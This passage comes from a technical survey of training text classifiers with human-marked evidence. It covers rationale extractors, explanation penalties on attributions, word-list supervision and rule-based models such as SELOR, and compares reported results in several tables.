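The top line corresponds to extracting first. If the evidence contains everything in the text that bears on the label, the last factor becomes *p*(*y* | *e*), a predictor that reads only the rationale. Both factors now involve *e*, so a method that learns only from marked evidence can't use an unmarked example at all. The alternative is to sum over every possible selection of words:

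*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ<sub>*e*</sub> *p*(*e* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *e*)

A review of 600 words has 2<sup>600</sup> selections, so in practice the extractor has to sample some of them, as in the methods above.

The other split avoids this sum. The probabilities *p*(*e* | *x*, *y*) of all possible selections add up to 1, so an unmarked example simply contributes *p*(*y* | *x*). If the marked examples come first, training maximises

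Σ<sub>*i*=1…*n*</sub> log *p*(*y<sub>i</sub>* | *x<sub>i</sub>*) + Σ<sub>*i*=1…*m*</sub> log *p*(*e<sub>i</sub>* | *x<sub>i</sub>*, *y<sub>i</sub>*)

This approach uses every label and every mark. It does not assume that the label depends only on the evidence, and the classifier can read the whole text.

For the second sum, Pruthi and colleagues use a conditional random field, a sequence tagger that scores all the tags in a text together. The score adds up how well each word's BERT representation fits its tag and how well neighbouring tags fit each other. The tagger then normalises the scores over all possible taggings to get probabilities. Because the score includes how neighbouring tags fit, the tagger can learn that people mark phrases rather than scattered words. The classifier uses the same BERT, so the labels also affect the representations that the tagger uses.

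The tagger also uses the review's label. It has one set of weights for matching words to tags in positive reviews and another for negative reviews, so "brilliant" can count as likely evidence in a positive review and unlikely evidence in a negative one. The tagger gets the true label during training and the predicted label at test time. A user can also ask for evidence for either label. For example, one reviewer reports that critics found a film "unfunny and dreadfully boring" but calls it "an enjoyable movie and a good time", and the tagger can extract either passage depending on the label.

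Pruthi and colleagues trained on 25,000 labelled IMDb reviews and 1,200 of the reviews that annotators had marked in 2007. They also tried a second task, detecting propaganda in sentences from news articles, with word-level marks for 5% of the sentences. The scores are token F1:

| Method | Film reviews | Propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| Words with the highest attention, no marks | 27.7 | 27.4 |
| Attention trained to match the marks | 43.1 | 34.2 |
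| Tagger trained on the marks alone | 42.6 | 39.1 |
| Tagger and classifier sharing BERT | 45.4 | 41.5 |
| The same, given the predicted label | 46.3 | 41.2 |
| The same, given the true label | 46.8 | 45.0 |

Most of the improvement on film reviews comes from the marks. A tagger that never saw the 25,000 labelled reviews scored 42.6. Sharing BERT with the classifier added 2.8 points, and the predicted label added another 0.9. Accuracy stayed at about 93%. The method of Paranjape and colleagues scored only 18.1 with 25% of the marks, but again it had to choose whole sentences, whereas people had marked phrases.

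On propaganda, the predicted label didn't help because it was often wrong. But a lower overlap score isn't always a fault. If the classifier wrongly predicts "positive", the tagger looks for words that support "positive", which will differ from the human marks but do explain the prediction to the user. In the user study by Chan and colleagues, A2R+P failed in the opposite way, by highlighting reasons for the correct label next to a wrong prediction.

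### Training both with three kinds of loss

UNIREX, the method that Chan and colleagues proposed with that study, also lets the predictor read the whole text. It adds losses for faithfulness and for agreement with people:

*L* = *L*<sub>label</sub> + α<sub>c</sub> *L*<sub>comp</sub> + α<sub>s</sub> *L*<sub>suff</sub> + α<sub>p</sub> *L*<sub>agree</sub>

The agreement loss is a cross-entropy for each word between the extractor's score and the human mark. The two faithfulness losses are trainable versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If ℓ(*x*) is the predictor's error on the true label when it reads *x*, and *r* is the extractor's current rationale, they are based on

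*L*<sub>comp</sub> = ℓ(*x*) − ℓ(*x* without *r*)

*L*<sub>suff</sub> = ℓ(*r* alone) − ℓ(*x*)

The first loss falls when removing the rationale hurts the prediction more, and the second falls when the rationale alone is enough for the prediction. Both losses have a lower limit, because otherwise the predictor could keep lowering *L*<sub>comp</sub> by getting worse on texts with the rationale removed. Chan and colleagues compute both losses for rationales of several lengths and average the results.

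UNIREX forms a rationale by keeping the highest-scoring words, a step that has no gradient. If the extractor and predictor are separate networks, the faithfulness losses therefore change only the predictor, and the extractor learns only from human marks. The predictor learns to depend on the words the extractor picks, rather than the extractor learning to describe what the predictor does. In the other version, the extractor and predictor share an encoder, the part of the network that turns words into representations, and all the losses change it.

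When few examples are marked, most training batches would contain hardly any of them, so UNIREX reserves a fixed part of every batch for marked examples. In the experiments with few marked examples, this was half of each batch of 32. SST has 6,920 training sentences. If people have marked 1% of them, about 70, each marked sentence appears roughly 100 times in one pass through the unmarked ones.

Chan and colleagues compared trained extractors with a fixed attribution formula on SST, with human marks for all the training sentences. The formula was integrated gradients, which blends gradually from a blank input to the real one and adds up the gradients along the way. It has no parameters of its own, so the agreement loss could only change its output by changing the predictor. AUPRC is on a scale of 0 to 100 here:

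| Source of the rationale | AUPRC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor with its own encoder | 85.8 | 93.8% |
| Extractor sharing the predictor's encoder | 82.6 | 93.7% |
| Integrated gradients, trained with the same losses | 47.6 | 93.3% |
| Random scores | 44.9 | 94.1% |

The formula barely beat random scores even after training on the marks, partly because Chan and colleagues used only three blending steps to save computing time. For a predictor trained only on labels, going from three steps to 1,000 raised the formula's AUPRC from 49.9 to 58.6. That is still 27 points below the separate extractor, which can learn to imitate people without changing how the predictor classifies.

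This is also why the faithfulness losses are needed. With the agreement loss alone, the separate extractor's rationales had a comprehensiveness of 0.14 (higher is better) and a sufficiency of 0.26 (lower is better). Adding the faithfulness losses changed these scores to 0.32 and 0.17 and lowered accuracy from 94.9% to 93.8%. At least by these scores, the predictor came to depend more on the highlighted words, but the losses train almost exactly what the scores measure.

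By default, the UNIREX extractor doesn't receive the predicted label, so it can make the same mistake as A2R+P when the predictor is wrong. Chan and colleagues argue that this matters little because training pushes the predictions towards the correct labels.

### Getting more out of a few marks

In all three designs, the extractor learns directly from human marks only on annotated examples. Later methods try to create a substitute for the missing marks.

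*Self-training with Few-shot Rationalization* (Bhat, Sordoni and Mukherjee, 2021) uses a model to produce the missing evidence marks. It starts with 100 examples per class that have both labels and marks, and treats the rest of the training set as unlabelled text. A "teacher" BERT learns to predict labels and marks from the small set, then adds them to the remaining texts. A "student" BERT learns from these predictions, with more weight on those the teacher was confident about. The student then becomes the next teacher, training again on the human examples to limit drift, and the cycle repeats.

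Bhat and colleagues add losses that describe a good rationale without reference to human marks. The student should reach the teacher's label from the rationale alone, and it should be as uncertain as possible when the rationale is hidden. Another loss, taken from Lei and colleagues, penalises long rationales and scattered words. The combination was important because, when the only requirement was that the rationale be enough for the label, the model selected almost everything, which always meets that requirement. On film reviews it found 93% of the human-marked words, but people had marked only 22% of the words it selected. Its token F1 was 35.7, higher than the 33.5 of the full method, so judging by this overlap score alone would have favoured the uninformative rationales.

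With 100 examples per class, self-training had very different effects on agreement across the five datasets, compared with a BERT trained only on the small set:

| Dataset | Token F1, small set only | Token F1, with self-training |
|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 18 | 21 |
| e-SNLI | 5 | 15 |
| FEVER | 15 | 51 |
| BoolQ | 16 | 18 |
| Evidence Inference | 30 | 19 |

The jump on FEVER is large for only 200 human examples, but it may be partly luck, since the same method scored 39 with a quarter of the training data. The label scores rose by two to six points on all five datasets, and labels degraded less than rationales over repeated cycles. For most datasets, the rationales began to drift after about ten rounds because the student kept learning from the teacher's mistakes, so Bhat and colleagues used the error on held-out human marks to decide when to stop training.

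Yeo and colleagues get their substitute marks from an entailment model, which classifies pairs of sentences as support, contradiction or neutral. In fact-checking, this is close to deciding whether a sentence is evidence. They convert human marks for 10% of the examples into these classes. A marked sentence counts as "support" if the example's label is "supported" and as "contradiction" if the label is "refuted", and every unmarked sentence counts as "neutral". They train the entailment model on these examples, then use it to mark every sentence in the training set. They train the extractor on the model's marks, never directly on the human ones, and the predictor receives only the extracted sentences.

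On FEVER, this gave a sentence-level F1 of 80.1, close to the 83.4 of an extractor trained on all the human marks. On MultiRC the figures were 56.4 and 64.1, and on BoolQ they were 29.6 and 76.0. The entailment model judges each sentence separately, but in BoolQ people sometimes marked six sentences in a row, some of which may look irrelevant on their own. The extractor selected only a fifth as many sentences as people did. The system also had help beyond the 10%, because the entailment model had already trained on several large collections of labelled sentence pairs.

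### Using the extractor's mistakes

An extractor's mistakes on annotated examples are also informative. Yue and colleagues give the example of a review that says a film "received a lukewarm response on review sites". An extractor trained without annotations selects these words because they predict a negative label, but a person judging the film wouldn't treat other people's opinions as the reason for that label.

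To find such shortcuts, Yue and colleagues first train an extractor and predictor without human marks, then run them on the examples that people have marked. A potential shortcut is any run of three or more words that the extractor selected and people did not. The predictor then learns to give every label the same probability when it reads only a shortcut. In a second version, another network learns to imitate the internal representations of shortcuts, so that the predictor can also learn to ignore them in unmarked texts.

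This approach treats every difference from the human marks as a mistake by the extractor, which is risky on film reviews because the marks there are incomplete. Some "shortcuts" must be good evidence that the annotators skipped. Still, the first version raised token F1 on film reviews from 30.4 to 33.2 and the label score from 89.8 to 94.3, compared with the same system without shortcuts.

Yue and colleagues also put several methods side by side, with human marks for 25% of the training examples. The scores are token F1:

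| Method | Movie Reviews | MultiRC | BoolQ | Evidence Inference | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract, then predict, no marks | 28.1 | 23.9 | 19.7 | 8.9 | 25.4 |
| The same, with marks for 25% | 30.4 | 55.4 | 43.0 | 25.1 | 40.7 |
| Paranjape and colleagues | 28.2 | 54.0 | 19.2 | 10.8 | 63.9 |
| Pruthi and colleagues | 32.2 | 55.8 | 43.6 | 14.8 | 44.9 |
| Bhat and colleagues | 31.0 | – | 51.0 | 9.0 | 39.0 |
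| Yue and colleagues, first version | 33.2 | 56.2 | 47.6 | 26.8 | 46.6 |

No method is best on every dataset. On MultiRC, almost any way of adding the marks gives the same large gain, while on film reviews none of them helps much. The scores aren't fully comparable, because the rows for Paranjape and colleagues and for Bhat and colleagues come from the original papers, and Bhat and colleagues used only 25% of the labels as well. The FEVER score of 63.9 comes from the experiment that Yeo and colleagues could not reproduce. Evidence Inference is the least informative about the methods, since the networks see only a small part of each report.

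### When extraction creates the shortcut

Yue and colleagues look for shortcuts already in the data. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows that extracting a rationale before making a prediction can create new ones. In one of its examples, the system correctly predicts "positive" for a review that praises a beer's look, but the rationale it extracts is a single full stop.

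Full stops say nothing about a beer, and positive and negative reviews both contain them. But the extractor has read the whole review and can choose what to pass on. If it tends to pick a full stop from positive reviews and a comma from negative ones, the predictor can learn this code and get the label right. In symbols, a pattern *T* can be uninformative in the data, so that *p*(*y* | *T*) = *p*(*y*), and still predict the label once an extractor *g* has done the selecting:

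*p*(*y* | *T*, *g*) ≠ *p*(*y*)

Training can then strengthen the code, because the extractor is rewarded for every correct prediction. Pruthi and colleagues had already noted in 2020 that the information-bottleneck loss allows this solution if the extractor selects words or punctuation marks instead of sentences.

To see how such a code might start, Liu and colleagues trained an extractor to select 10% of each review regardless of the label. A predictor trained on these snippets reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% from the same snippets, so they contained little real sentiment. The first predictor's high accuracy did not carry over to new reviews, which suggests that much of it was memorisation. When the extractor and predictor are trained together, the extractor learns from the predictor's performance on the training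 reviews, so it may get credit for meaningless selections.

Their remedy adds a third network, an attacker, which searches each review for a snippet that makes the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of "positive", the attacker can find one in any negative review. The predictor is then trained to give both labels equal probability for the attacker's snippets. The attacker may also select genuine praise from a negative review. Liu and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because praise is more common in positive reviews and the predictor will still count it as positive.

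When rationales covered about 10% of the text, the attacker raised token F1 against human marks from 48.8 to 57.8 for appearance, from 63.7 to 66.6 for aroma and from 58.7 to 62.0 for palate. Each figure comes from a single training run, but agreement improved in all nine combinations of aspect and rationale length. The attacker could usually flip the prediction before the remedy, but only about half the time afterwards.

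Liu and colleagues used no human marks in training, but marking part of the dataset would only partly prevent the problem. In Paranjape and colleagues' scheme, for example, training on the unmarked 75% of examples still rewards the extractor for anything that helps the predictor, although a code is harder to hide in whole sentences than in punctuation. UNIREX and Pruthi and colleagues' tagger avoid this particular failure because their predictors read the full text and don't rely on the extractor for information.

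## Penalising a model whose attributions differ from human evidence

An explanation penalty needs no extractor. It acts on the classifier's own attributions, so training can bring them closer to the human rationale only by changing the classifier. Hartmann and Sonntag call this the dominant way to learn from highlighted evidence. The loss has two terms:

*L* = *L*<sub>label</sub> + λ · *d*(*a*, *r*)

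Here *a* is the list of attributions, one score per word, and *r* is the human rationale, with a 1 for each marked word and a 0 for the rest. The function *d* measures the distance between them, and λ sets the weight of this distance relative to the label error.

### One training step

Take the five-word review "Horror film that lacks cohesion", with the label "negative" and human marks on "lacks" and "cohesion". Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, set out a training step that works like this:

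1. The classifier reads the sentence and predicts a label, which gives the label loss.
2. An attribution method computes a score for each word. If the classifier splits words into pieces, the scores of the pieces are combined.
3. The distance between these scores and the marks, multiplied by λ, is added to the label loss.
4. Backpropagation works out how each weight in the network affects the total, and adjusts the weights to lower it.

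Training skips steps 2 and 3 for any sentence without marks, so the same procedure works on partly annotated data, and nobody has to mark sentences at test time.

The scores and marks also need a common scale. Attention weights add up to 1 over the sentence, so two marked words can't both have a weight of 1. When Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) penalise attention in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, they therefore divide each mark by the number of marked words, which gives "lacks" and "cohesion" a target of 0.5 each. For gradient-based scores, they keep the targets at 1 and 0.

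### Marking what the model should ignore

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used marks of the opposite kind, which show what is irrelevant. Let *A<sub>nd</sub>* be 1 if a person has marked feature *d* of example *n* as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. Their penalty is

λ<sub>1</sub> Σ<sub>*n*</sub> Σ<sub>*d*</sub> ( *A<sub>nd</sub>* · ∂/∂*x<sub>nd</sub>* Σ<sub>*k*</sub> log *ŷ<sub>nk</sub>* )²

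where *ŷ<sub>nk</sub>* is the predicted probability of class *k*. The derivative measures how much the log probabilities would move if the feature changed slightly. Training pushes it towards zero wherever *A* is 1 and leaves it alone elsewhere.

They considered enlarging the gradients of relevant features instead, but a classifier that is far from changing its prediction should have small gradients even for relevant features, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be.

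One test of the penalty added a misleading feature to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each training image had a small grey square in one corner, and the square's shade corresponded to the digit. In the test images the shade was random. A small network that scored 96% on ordinary digits got 99.6% of these training images right but only 55% of the test images. When the squares were marked as irrelevant and the penalty was applied, test accuracy returned to its ordinary level. These conditions were favourable, since the marks were exact, covered every training image and didn't overlap with the digit.

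Choosing λ<sub>1</sub> by accuracy on held-out data, the usual way, fails if those data contain the same misleading square, because a classifier that relies on the square will score best. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ<sub>1</sub> until the penalty and the label loss are about the same size. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference.

They also describe a version for when nobody knows which features to mark as irrelevant. It trains a classifier, marks the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant, trains another classifier, and repeats. This produces a handful of accurate classifiers that work in different ways, in effect a sample from the Rashomon set, and an expert can choose among them. On the digits with planted squares, the second classifier already reached ordinary accuracy.

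### "Use this" and "do not use this"

A "do not use this" mark rules out one shortcut without restricting what else the classifier uses, but someone has to know about the shortcut first. Most human rationales for text are "use this" marks, which don't require that knowledge. But training on them usually treats every unmarked word as irrelevant, including good evidence that the annotator skipped.

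Ross and colleagues compared two ways of marking pixels as irrelevant, using artificial 25-pixel images that a classifier could sort by either of two rules, one about the four corners and one about three pixels at the top. Without a penalty, the network always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant made it switch to the other rule, though this lowered accuracy when there were few training examples. Marking everything except the corners as irrelevant, which in effect told the network to use the corners, let it reach 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without marks. This rules out 21 pixels instead of four, so the network has much less to learn.

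With attention, the two kinds of mark are hard to separate. *X-MuTeST* (2026), which covers hate speech in several languages, uses the loss −Σ *r<sub>i</sub>* log *a<sub>i</sub>*, in which only marked words appear. But because attention weights add up to 1, raising the total weight on marked words lowers the total on the rest.

Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, tested the two parts separately on vision transformers, image classifiers built on attention. Their marks came from other models. A language model listed typical parts of each class, such as a bird's long beak, and a segmentation model located them in 1,500 training images. One loss term raises relevance inside these regions and another lowers it outside. The figures are accuracy in per cent for one of the networks:

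| Training | Ordinary photographs | Photographs chosen to be hard | Art and cartoons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 81.5 | 16.1 | 33.8 |
| Both terms | 82.6 | 24.1 | 36.3 |
| Only "do not use this" | 81.3 | 24.1 | 34.4 |
| Only "use this" | 82.5 | 19.1 | 35.1 |

On the hard photographs, where backgrounds often mislead the model, the "do not use this" term produced nearly all of the improvement. On art and cartoons, which have simpler backgrounds, the "use this" term mattered more. The comparison isn't quite even, because the "do not use this" term had more than twice the weight.

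### Which attributions to penalise

The attribution method has to be cheap, because training runs it on every marked example in every pass through the data. It also has to be differentiable, or step 4 could not use the penalty. These are the main candidates for text:

| Scores | How they are computed | Part of the network covered | Extra cost in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | Average the attention weights in the last layer | Last layer only | Almost none |
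| Attention rollout | Combine the attention weights of successive layers | Attention in all layers | Some matrix multiplication |
| Gradient times input | Multiply each word's representation by its gradient | Whole network | One backward pass, plus the gradient of the gradient |
| Integrated gradients | Add up gradients at several points between a blank input and the real one | Whole network | The same again for each point |

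Computing the gradient of the gradient takes the most time and memory. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, timed the penalty from Ross and colleagues on the digits with planted squares. With the penalty, an epoch (one pass through the training data) took 11.2 seconds instead of 4.7, and peak memory rose from 27 to 46 megabytes. Such increases are a real constraint for large networks, though not for small ones. LIME is even slower because it uses many altered copies of each input. In Ross and colleagues' timings, one LIME explanation of a digit took 1.5 seconds, while one gradient took less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

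Attribution scores that take little compute are also easier to bring into line with human evidence. Ferreira and colleagues trained classifiers on film-review sentences with each of three penalties and measured how well the attributions agreed with the human marks, on a scale from 0 to 100. Penalising top-layer attention raised its agreement from 35.6 to 78.6. Agreement rose only from 27.9 to 28.7 when they penalised attention rollout, and from 50.7 to 53.8 when they penalised gradient times input. They attribute the difference partly to the network's ability to satisfy the penalty by changing its last layer while leaving the rest of its computation mostly unchanged.

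### How to measure the distance

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared six choices of *d* in *ER-TEST*. They trained BigBird, a relative of BERT that can read long texts, on either SST, the film-review sentences used in the UNIREX study, or e-SNLI, the sentence pairs with highlighted evidence. Every training example had human marks, and each result averages three training runs with different random seeds.

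No version was significantly more accurate on new SST sentences than a classifier trained without a penalty, so Joshi and colleagues compared the measures mainly on other data. The last two columns below show the average of their accuracy figures for product reviews, restaurant reviews and long film reviews. The average without a penalty was 90.9%.

| Measure | Formula for scores *a* and marks *r* | Penalty on gradient times input | Penalty on top-layer attention |
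|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | mean of (*a<sub>t</sub>* − *r<sub>t</sub>*)² | 90.9 | 94.1 |
| Absolute error | mean of \|*a<sub>t</sub>* − *r<sub>t</sub>*\| | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| Huber loss | squared for small errors, absolute for large ones | 91.5 | 94.2 |
| Cross-entropy | mean of −*r<sub>t</sub>* log *a<sub>t</sub>* | 91.5 | 93.4 |
| KL divergence | mean of *r<sub>t</sub>* log(*r<sub>t</sub>* / *a<sub>t</sub>*) | 92.7 | 94.2 |
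| Ranking loss | Σ over marked words of min(*a<sub>t</sub>* / *u* − 1, 0)² | 87.3 | 93.6 |

In the last row, *u* is the highest score of any unmarked word. The ranking loss is therefore zero as soon as every marked word scores at least as high as every unmarked one, whatever the scores are. Absolute error is zero only if the scores equal the marks. Here are two invented sets of attributions for the five-word review:

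| | Horror | film | that | lacks | cohesion | Absolute error | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human marks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | | |
| First classifier | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Second classifier | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.016 |

For the first classifier, the absolute error is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.7) / 5 = 0.30, so training would keep raising the score for "cohesion" and lowering the score for "horror". The ranking loss is already zero because the marked words' scores, 0.5 and 0.3, both exceed the highest unmarked score, 0.2. The second classifier scores "horror" above "cohesion", which gives a ranking loss of (0.7/0.8 − 1)² ≈ 0.016, but its absolute error is lower than the first classifier's because its scores for the two marked words are closer to 1.

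Joshi and colleagues attribute the good result for absolute error on sentiment to its moderate strictness. Each word is either marked or unmarked, but the marked words in a review are unlikely to be equally important, so a classifier needs some freedom to score them differently. In their view, most of the other measures penalise any departure from the marks too heavily and make the classifier overconfident about which words matter in unfamiliar text. They consider the ranking loss too lenient, because marked words need only score slightly higher than the others, so the classifier learns too little from the marks.

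This is plausible for the ranking loss but doesn't fit squared error well. When scores lie between 0 and 1, squaring an error makes it smaller, so squared error penalises small departures less than the ranking loss does. A score 0.3 away from a mark gets a penalty of 0.09 instead of 0.3.

Joshi and colleagues set the Huber loss to switch from squared to absolute error when the average absolute error reaches 1, which is the largest value it can have. Their Huber loss is therefore always half the squared error, and any difference between the Huber and squared-error rows of the table must come from the effective size of λ or from chance. With UNIREX's trained extractor as the source of the scores, the two rows differed by 7.6 points on restaurant reviews. Compared with that difference, the lead of absolute error with gradient times input is suggestive at best, and with attention the choice of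 measure hardly matters. Joshi and colleagues also trained on e-SNLI and tested on other sentence pairs, where no measure was consistently best. The ranking loss had the highest average with gradient times input, but the gap was no larger than the variation between runs.

Joshi and colleagues also tried marks from word lists and marks for only part of the training set.

### Penalising groups of pixels

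Rieger and colleagues replaced gradients with contextual decomposition, which splits a network's output into two parts. One part, β, comes from a chosen group of features, and the other comes from everything else. The method carries this split forward through the network layer by layer. The penalty is

λ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*S*</sub> | β(*x<sub>i,S</sub>*) − target<sub>*i,S*</sub> |

where *S* is a group of features in example *i* and the target is the importance the group should have, usually zero.

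Scoring a group of pixels together makes it possible to penalise patterns that no single pixel reveals. In one test, each digit had its own colour during training, and the colours were inverted in the test images. Rieger and colleagues penalised the importance of single pixels, because a pixel on its own can show colour but not shape. This raised accuracy from 0.2% to 31%, while the penalty from Ross and colleagues left it at 0.2%. Guessing would give 10%, so the network had learned something about shape, but not much.

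Their more realistic test used photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch next to them and none of the cancerous ones did, so a network could learn "patch means benign". Rieger and colleagues located the patches automatically by looking for regions whose colour was far from typical white skin, which saved them from marking thousands of images by hand. They then penalised any importance the network gave to these regions. The F1 scores are for test images without patches:

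| Training | F1 |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.56 |
| No penalty, images with patches left out | 0.59 |
| Gradient penalty (Ross and colleagues) | 0.46 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.61 |

Simply leaving out the images with patches gave more than half of the improvement. The gradient penalty's poor result is also weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because the penalty used so much memory that Rieger and colleagues had to train with small batches and couldn't try many settings.

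They present contextual decomposition as less computationally demanding because it avoids the gradient of the gradient. But on the small digit network it was slower than the gradient penalty, at 17.1 seconds per epoch, and used more memory. It reduces computation when most of a pretrained network stays fixed and only the last layers are trained, as in the skin experiment. A bigger obstacle is that it needs separate rules for each type of layer. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that this may make it difficult or impossible to use with attention-based networks, which now dominate work on text.

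### Gradients that change nearby

A gradient describes a network's behaviour only very close to one input. The output might stay the same after a tiny change in the grey square's shade but change sharply after a slightly larger one. The penalty from Ross and colleagues would then be close to zero even though the network relies on the square.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalise the largest gradient anywhere near the training example:

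λ · max<sub>‖ξ‖ < ε</sub> ‖ *m* ⊙ ∇*f*(*x* + *m* ⊙ ξ) ‖

The mask *m* is 1 for irrelevant features, so the change ξ affects only those. Finding the exact maximum is intractable for large networks, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it by trying random changes, searching for a bad one with gradient steps, or computing an upper bound.

They report accuracy on the predefined group of test examples where each network does worst. On the skin images, this was 52% without a penalty, 63% with the penalty from Ross and colleagues and 78% with random changes. The Ross penalty helped here, unlike in Rieger and colleagues' experiment, but it cut average accuracy from 82% to 73%, while random changes raised it to 87%. On film reviews with planted cues, BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from nearly zero to 65% with the Ross penalty and 83% with the gradient search, though these two results varied a lot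 between runs, with standard deviations of 20 and 12 points.

### Newer and larger models

Recent work has extended these penalties to more demanding images. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) handles medical scans that can show several diseases at once. It computes a separate heatmap for each disease and compares it with the region an expert marked for that disease, in both convolutional networks and transformers. Elisha and colleagues checked their vision transformers' relevance maps against human-drawn object outlines, and for one network the overlap rose from 60% to 71%. They also found that the penalty needs a second loss that holds the network to its original predictions. Without it, the maps closely resembled the outlines but accuracy fell severely.

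Most work on text still uses classifiers about the size of BERT. Qureshi and colleagues tried the penalty with four kinds of attribution in a hate-speech classifier. Penalising attention and penalising LIME scores both gave a label F1 of 0.84 on English posts, up from 0.82 without a penalty. The attention scores overlapped well with the human marks, with a token F1 of 0.60, but the LIME scores hardly did, at 0.22. They conclude that penalties on gradients and attention improve agreement, but their results table gives no agreement scores for the classifier without a penalty, so the differences in agreement could come from the attribution methods themselves.

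Penalising attributions is harder for large language models that write their answers, because computing the attributions takes a lot of compute. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) instead computes attributions in advance and uses them to build pairs of written explanations, one better than the other. The model then learns from these pairs by preference optimisation. This brought the explanations closer to the attributions without lowering accuracy on the task, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did not produce comparable gains. Unlike an explanation penalty, this method judges explanations against the model's own attributions and uses no human marks.

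## Giving the model rules instead of marked examples

People who highlight phrases supervise a model one example at a time. A rule, such as "words like 'dull' and 'brilliant' are evidence about a film", can apply to thousands of examples, but nobody checks whether it fits each one.

### Word lists

The simplest way to use such a statement is to feed a word list into an explanation penalty. Joshi and colleagues merged two existing sentiment lists, AFINN and SenticNet, into one with about 170,000 words and phrases. They discarded 136 entries that were positive in one list and negative in the other. They then treated every listed word in an SST training sentence as marked and every other word as unmarked. About 93% of the sentences contained at least one listed word, and the rest contributed only their label loss.

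Marks from a word list are cruder than a person's. A person marks words that support the label, whereas a list also marks "enjoyable" in a negative review. A sentiment list may well include "horror", and it would then mark the wrong word in every horror review.

Even so, lists did about as well as sentence-by-sentence human marks when Joshi and colleagues tested the classifiers on other kinds of review. The figures are accuracy in per cent, with absolute error as the distance between attributions and marks:

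| Penalty | Source of marks | SST | Product reviews | Restaurant reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 |
| Gradient times input | People | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| Gradient times input | Word list | 94.5 | 92.0 | 94.1 | 95.8 |
| Top-layer attention | People | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| Top-layer attention | Word list | 94.4 | 91.7 | 94.7 | 94.3 |

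Most of the differences between using human marks and using word lists are within the variation between training runs. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a word list transfers well because it contains general knowledge about sentiment, while the human marks also reflect the particular sentences in SST.

They also used contrast sets, in which people had edited IMDb reviews to change their meaning. With the gradient penalty, a classifier got every version of a review right for 73.9% of reviews without marks, 81.5% with human marks and 83.5% with the list. The list's lead over human marks is doubtful because the results table gives the same figure and standard deviation for the list with the attention penalty, so one of the two may be a copying error.

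Lists did worse than human marks on functional tests, which are artificial sentences that each check one skill, such as handling negation or typing errors. Three of the six classifiers trained on human marks failed less often on average than the classifier without a penalty, but only one of the six trained on the list did. Joshi and colleagues suspect that a fixed list hinders the classifier when a sentence requires knowledge specific to the dataset.

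A list can also contain words the model should ignore. Hate-speech classifiers often react to any mention of a group, such as "Muslim" or "gay", so Joshi and colleagues marked these words as unimportant and all others as important. To measure bias, they added up the gaps between each group's false-alarm rate and the overall rate. On posts from the forum used for training, the ranking loss cut this total from 1.11 to 0.56, but the other four distance measures raised it. Those four probably raised it because they push every other word in the post, even "the", towards the maximum score, which the more lenient ranking loss does not do.

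All of these tests measure accuracy or errors. They don't show whether the attributions ended up closer to what a person would mark.

### Rules that the model generates

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning*, leave the choice of words to the model and ask people only what form a reason may take. They argue that marking every example is expensive, and that forcing a model to decide exactly as people do could limit what it learns or teach it human biases. Their method, SELOR, converts an existing network into one that predicts by means of a rule, such as

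awesome ≥ 2 AND tasty ≥ 1 ⇒ positive

Each condition on the left is an atom. Together the atoms form the antecedent α, which serves as the explanation.

In the main experiments on text, an atom was the condition that the input contains a particular word from the 5,000 most frequent. For tables of personal data, atoms were conditions such as "age < 28". A rule could join up to four atoms with AND. These choices were the only human guidance about explanations, and nobody marked an example or judged a rule during training.

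SELOR splits the probability of label *y* for input *x* into three factors:

*p*(*y* | *x*, *b*) ∝ Σ<sub>α</sub> *p*(*b* | α) · *p*(*y* | α) · *p*(α | *x*)

The human prior *p*(*b* | α) reflects people's beliefs *b* about what rules should look like. The rule's confidence *p*(*y* | α) is the probability of the label when the antecedent holds. The last factor, *p*(α | *x*), is the probability that the network generates this rule for this input. In practice SELOR draws one rule per input instead of summing over all of them. For "A horror movie that lacks cohesion", it works like this:

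1. A network such as BERT reads the sentence. SELOR has replaced its final prediction layer with a rule generator.
2. The generator picks atoms one at a time, choosing only from words that occur in the sentence. It can also leave a place empty.
3. A separate network, the estimator, receives the rule without the sentence and returns the probability of each label.
4. During training, the generator learns to pick rules that give the correct label high confidence.

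The estimator is already trained by step 4 and doesn't change. This prevents the kind of code in which an extractor selects a full stop to mean "positive", because a rule about full stops would have a confidence of about 50% and be useless. But if a mixed review contains both "great" and "overpriced", the generator can still select either word, and the rule that SELOR shows doesn't explain why it selected one over the other.

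### Confidence in a rule

The obvious estimate of confidence is the share *p̂* of matching training examples that have the label. That is unreliable for rare rules, so Lee and colleagues pull it towards an even split:

*p*(*y* | α) ≈ (*p̂* · *n* + β) / (*n* + *K*β)

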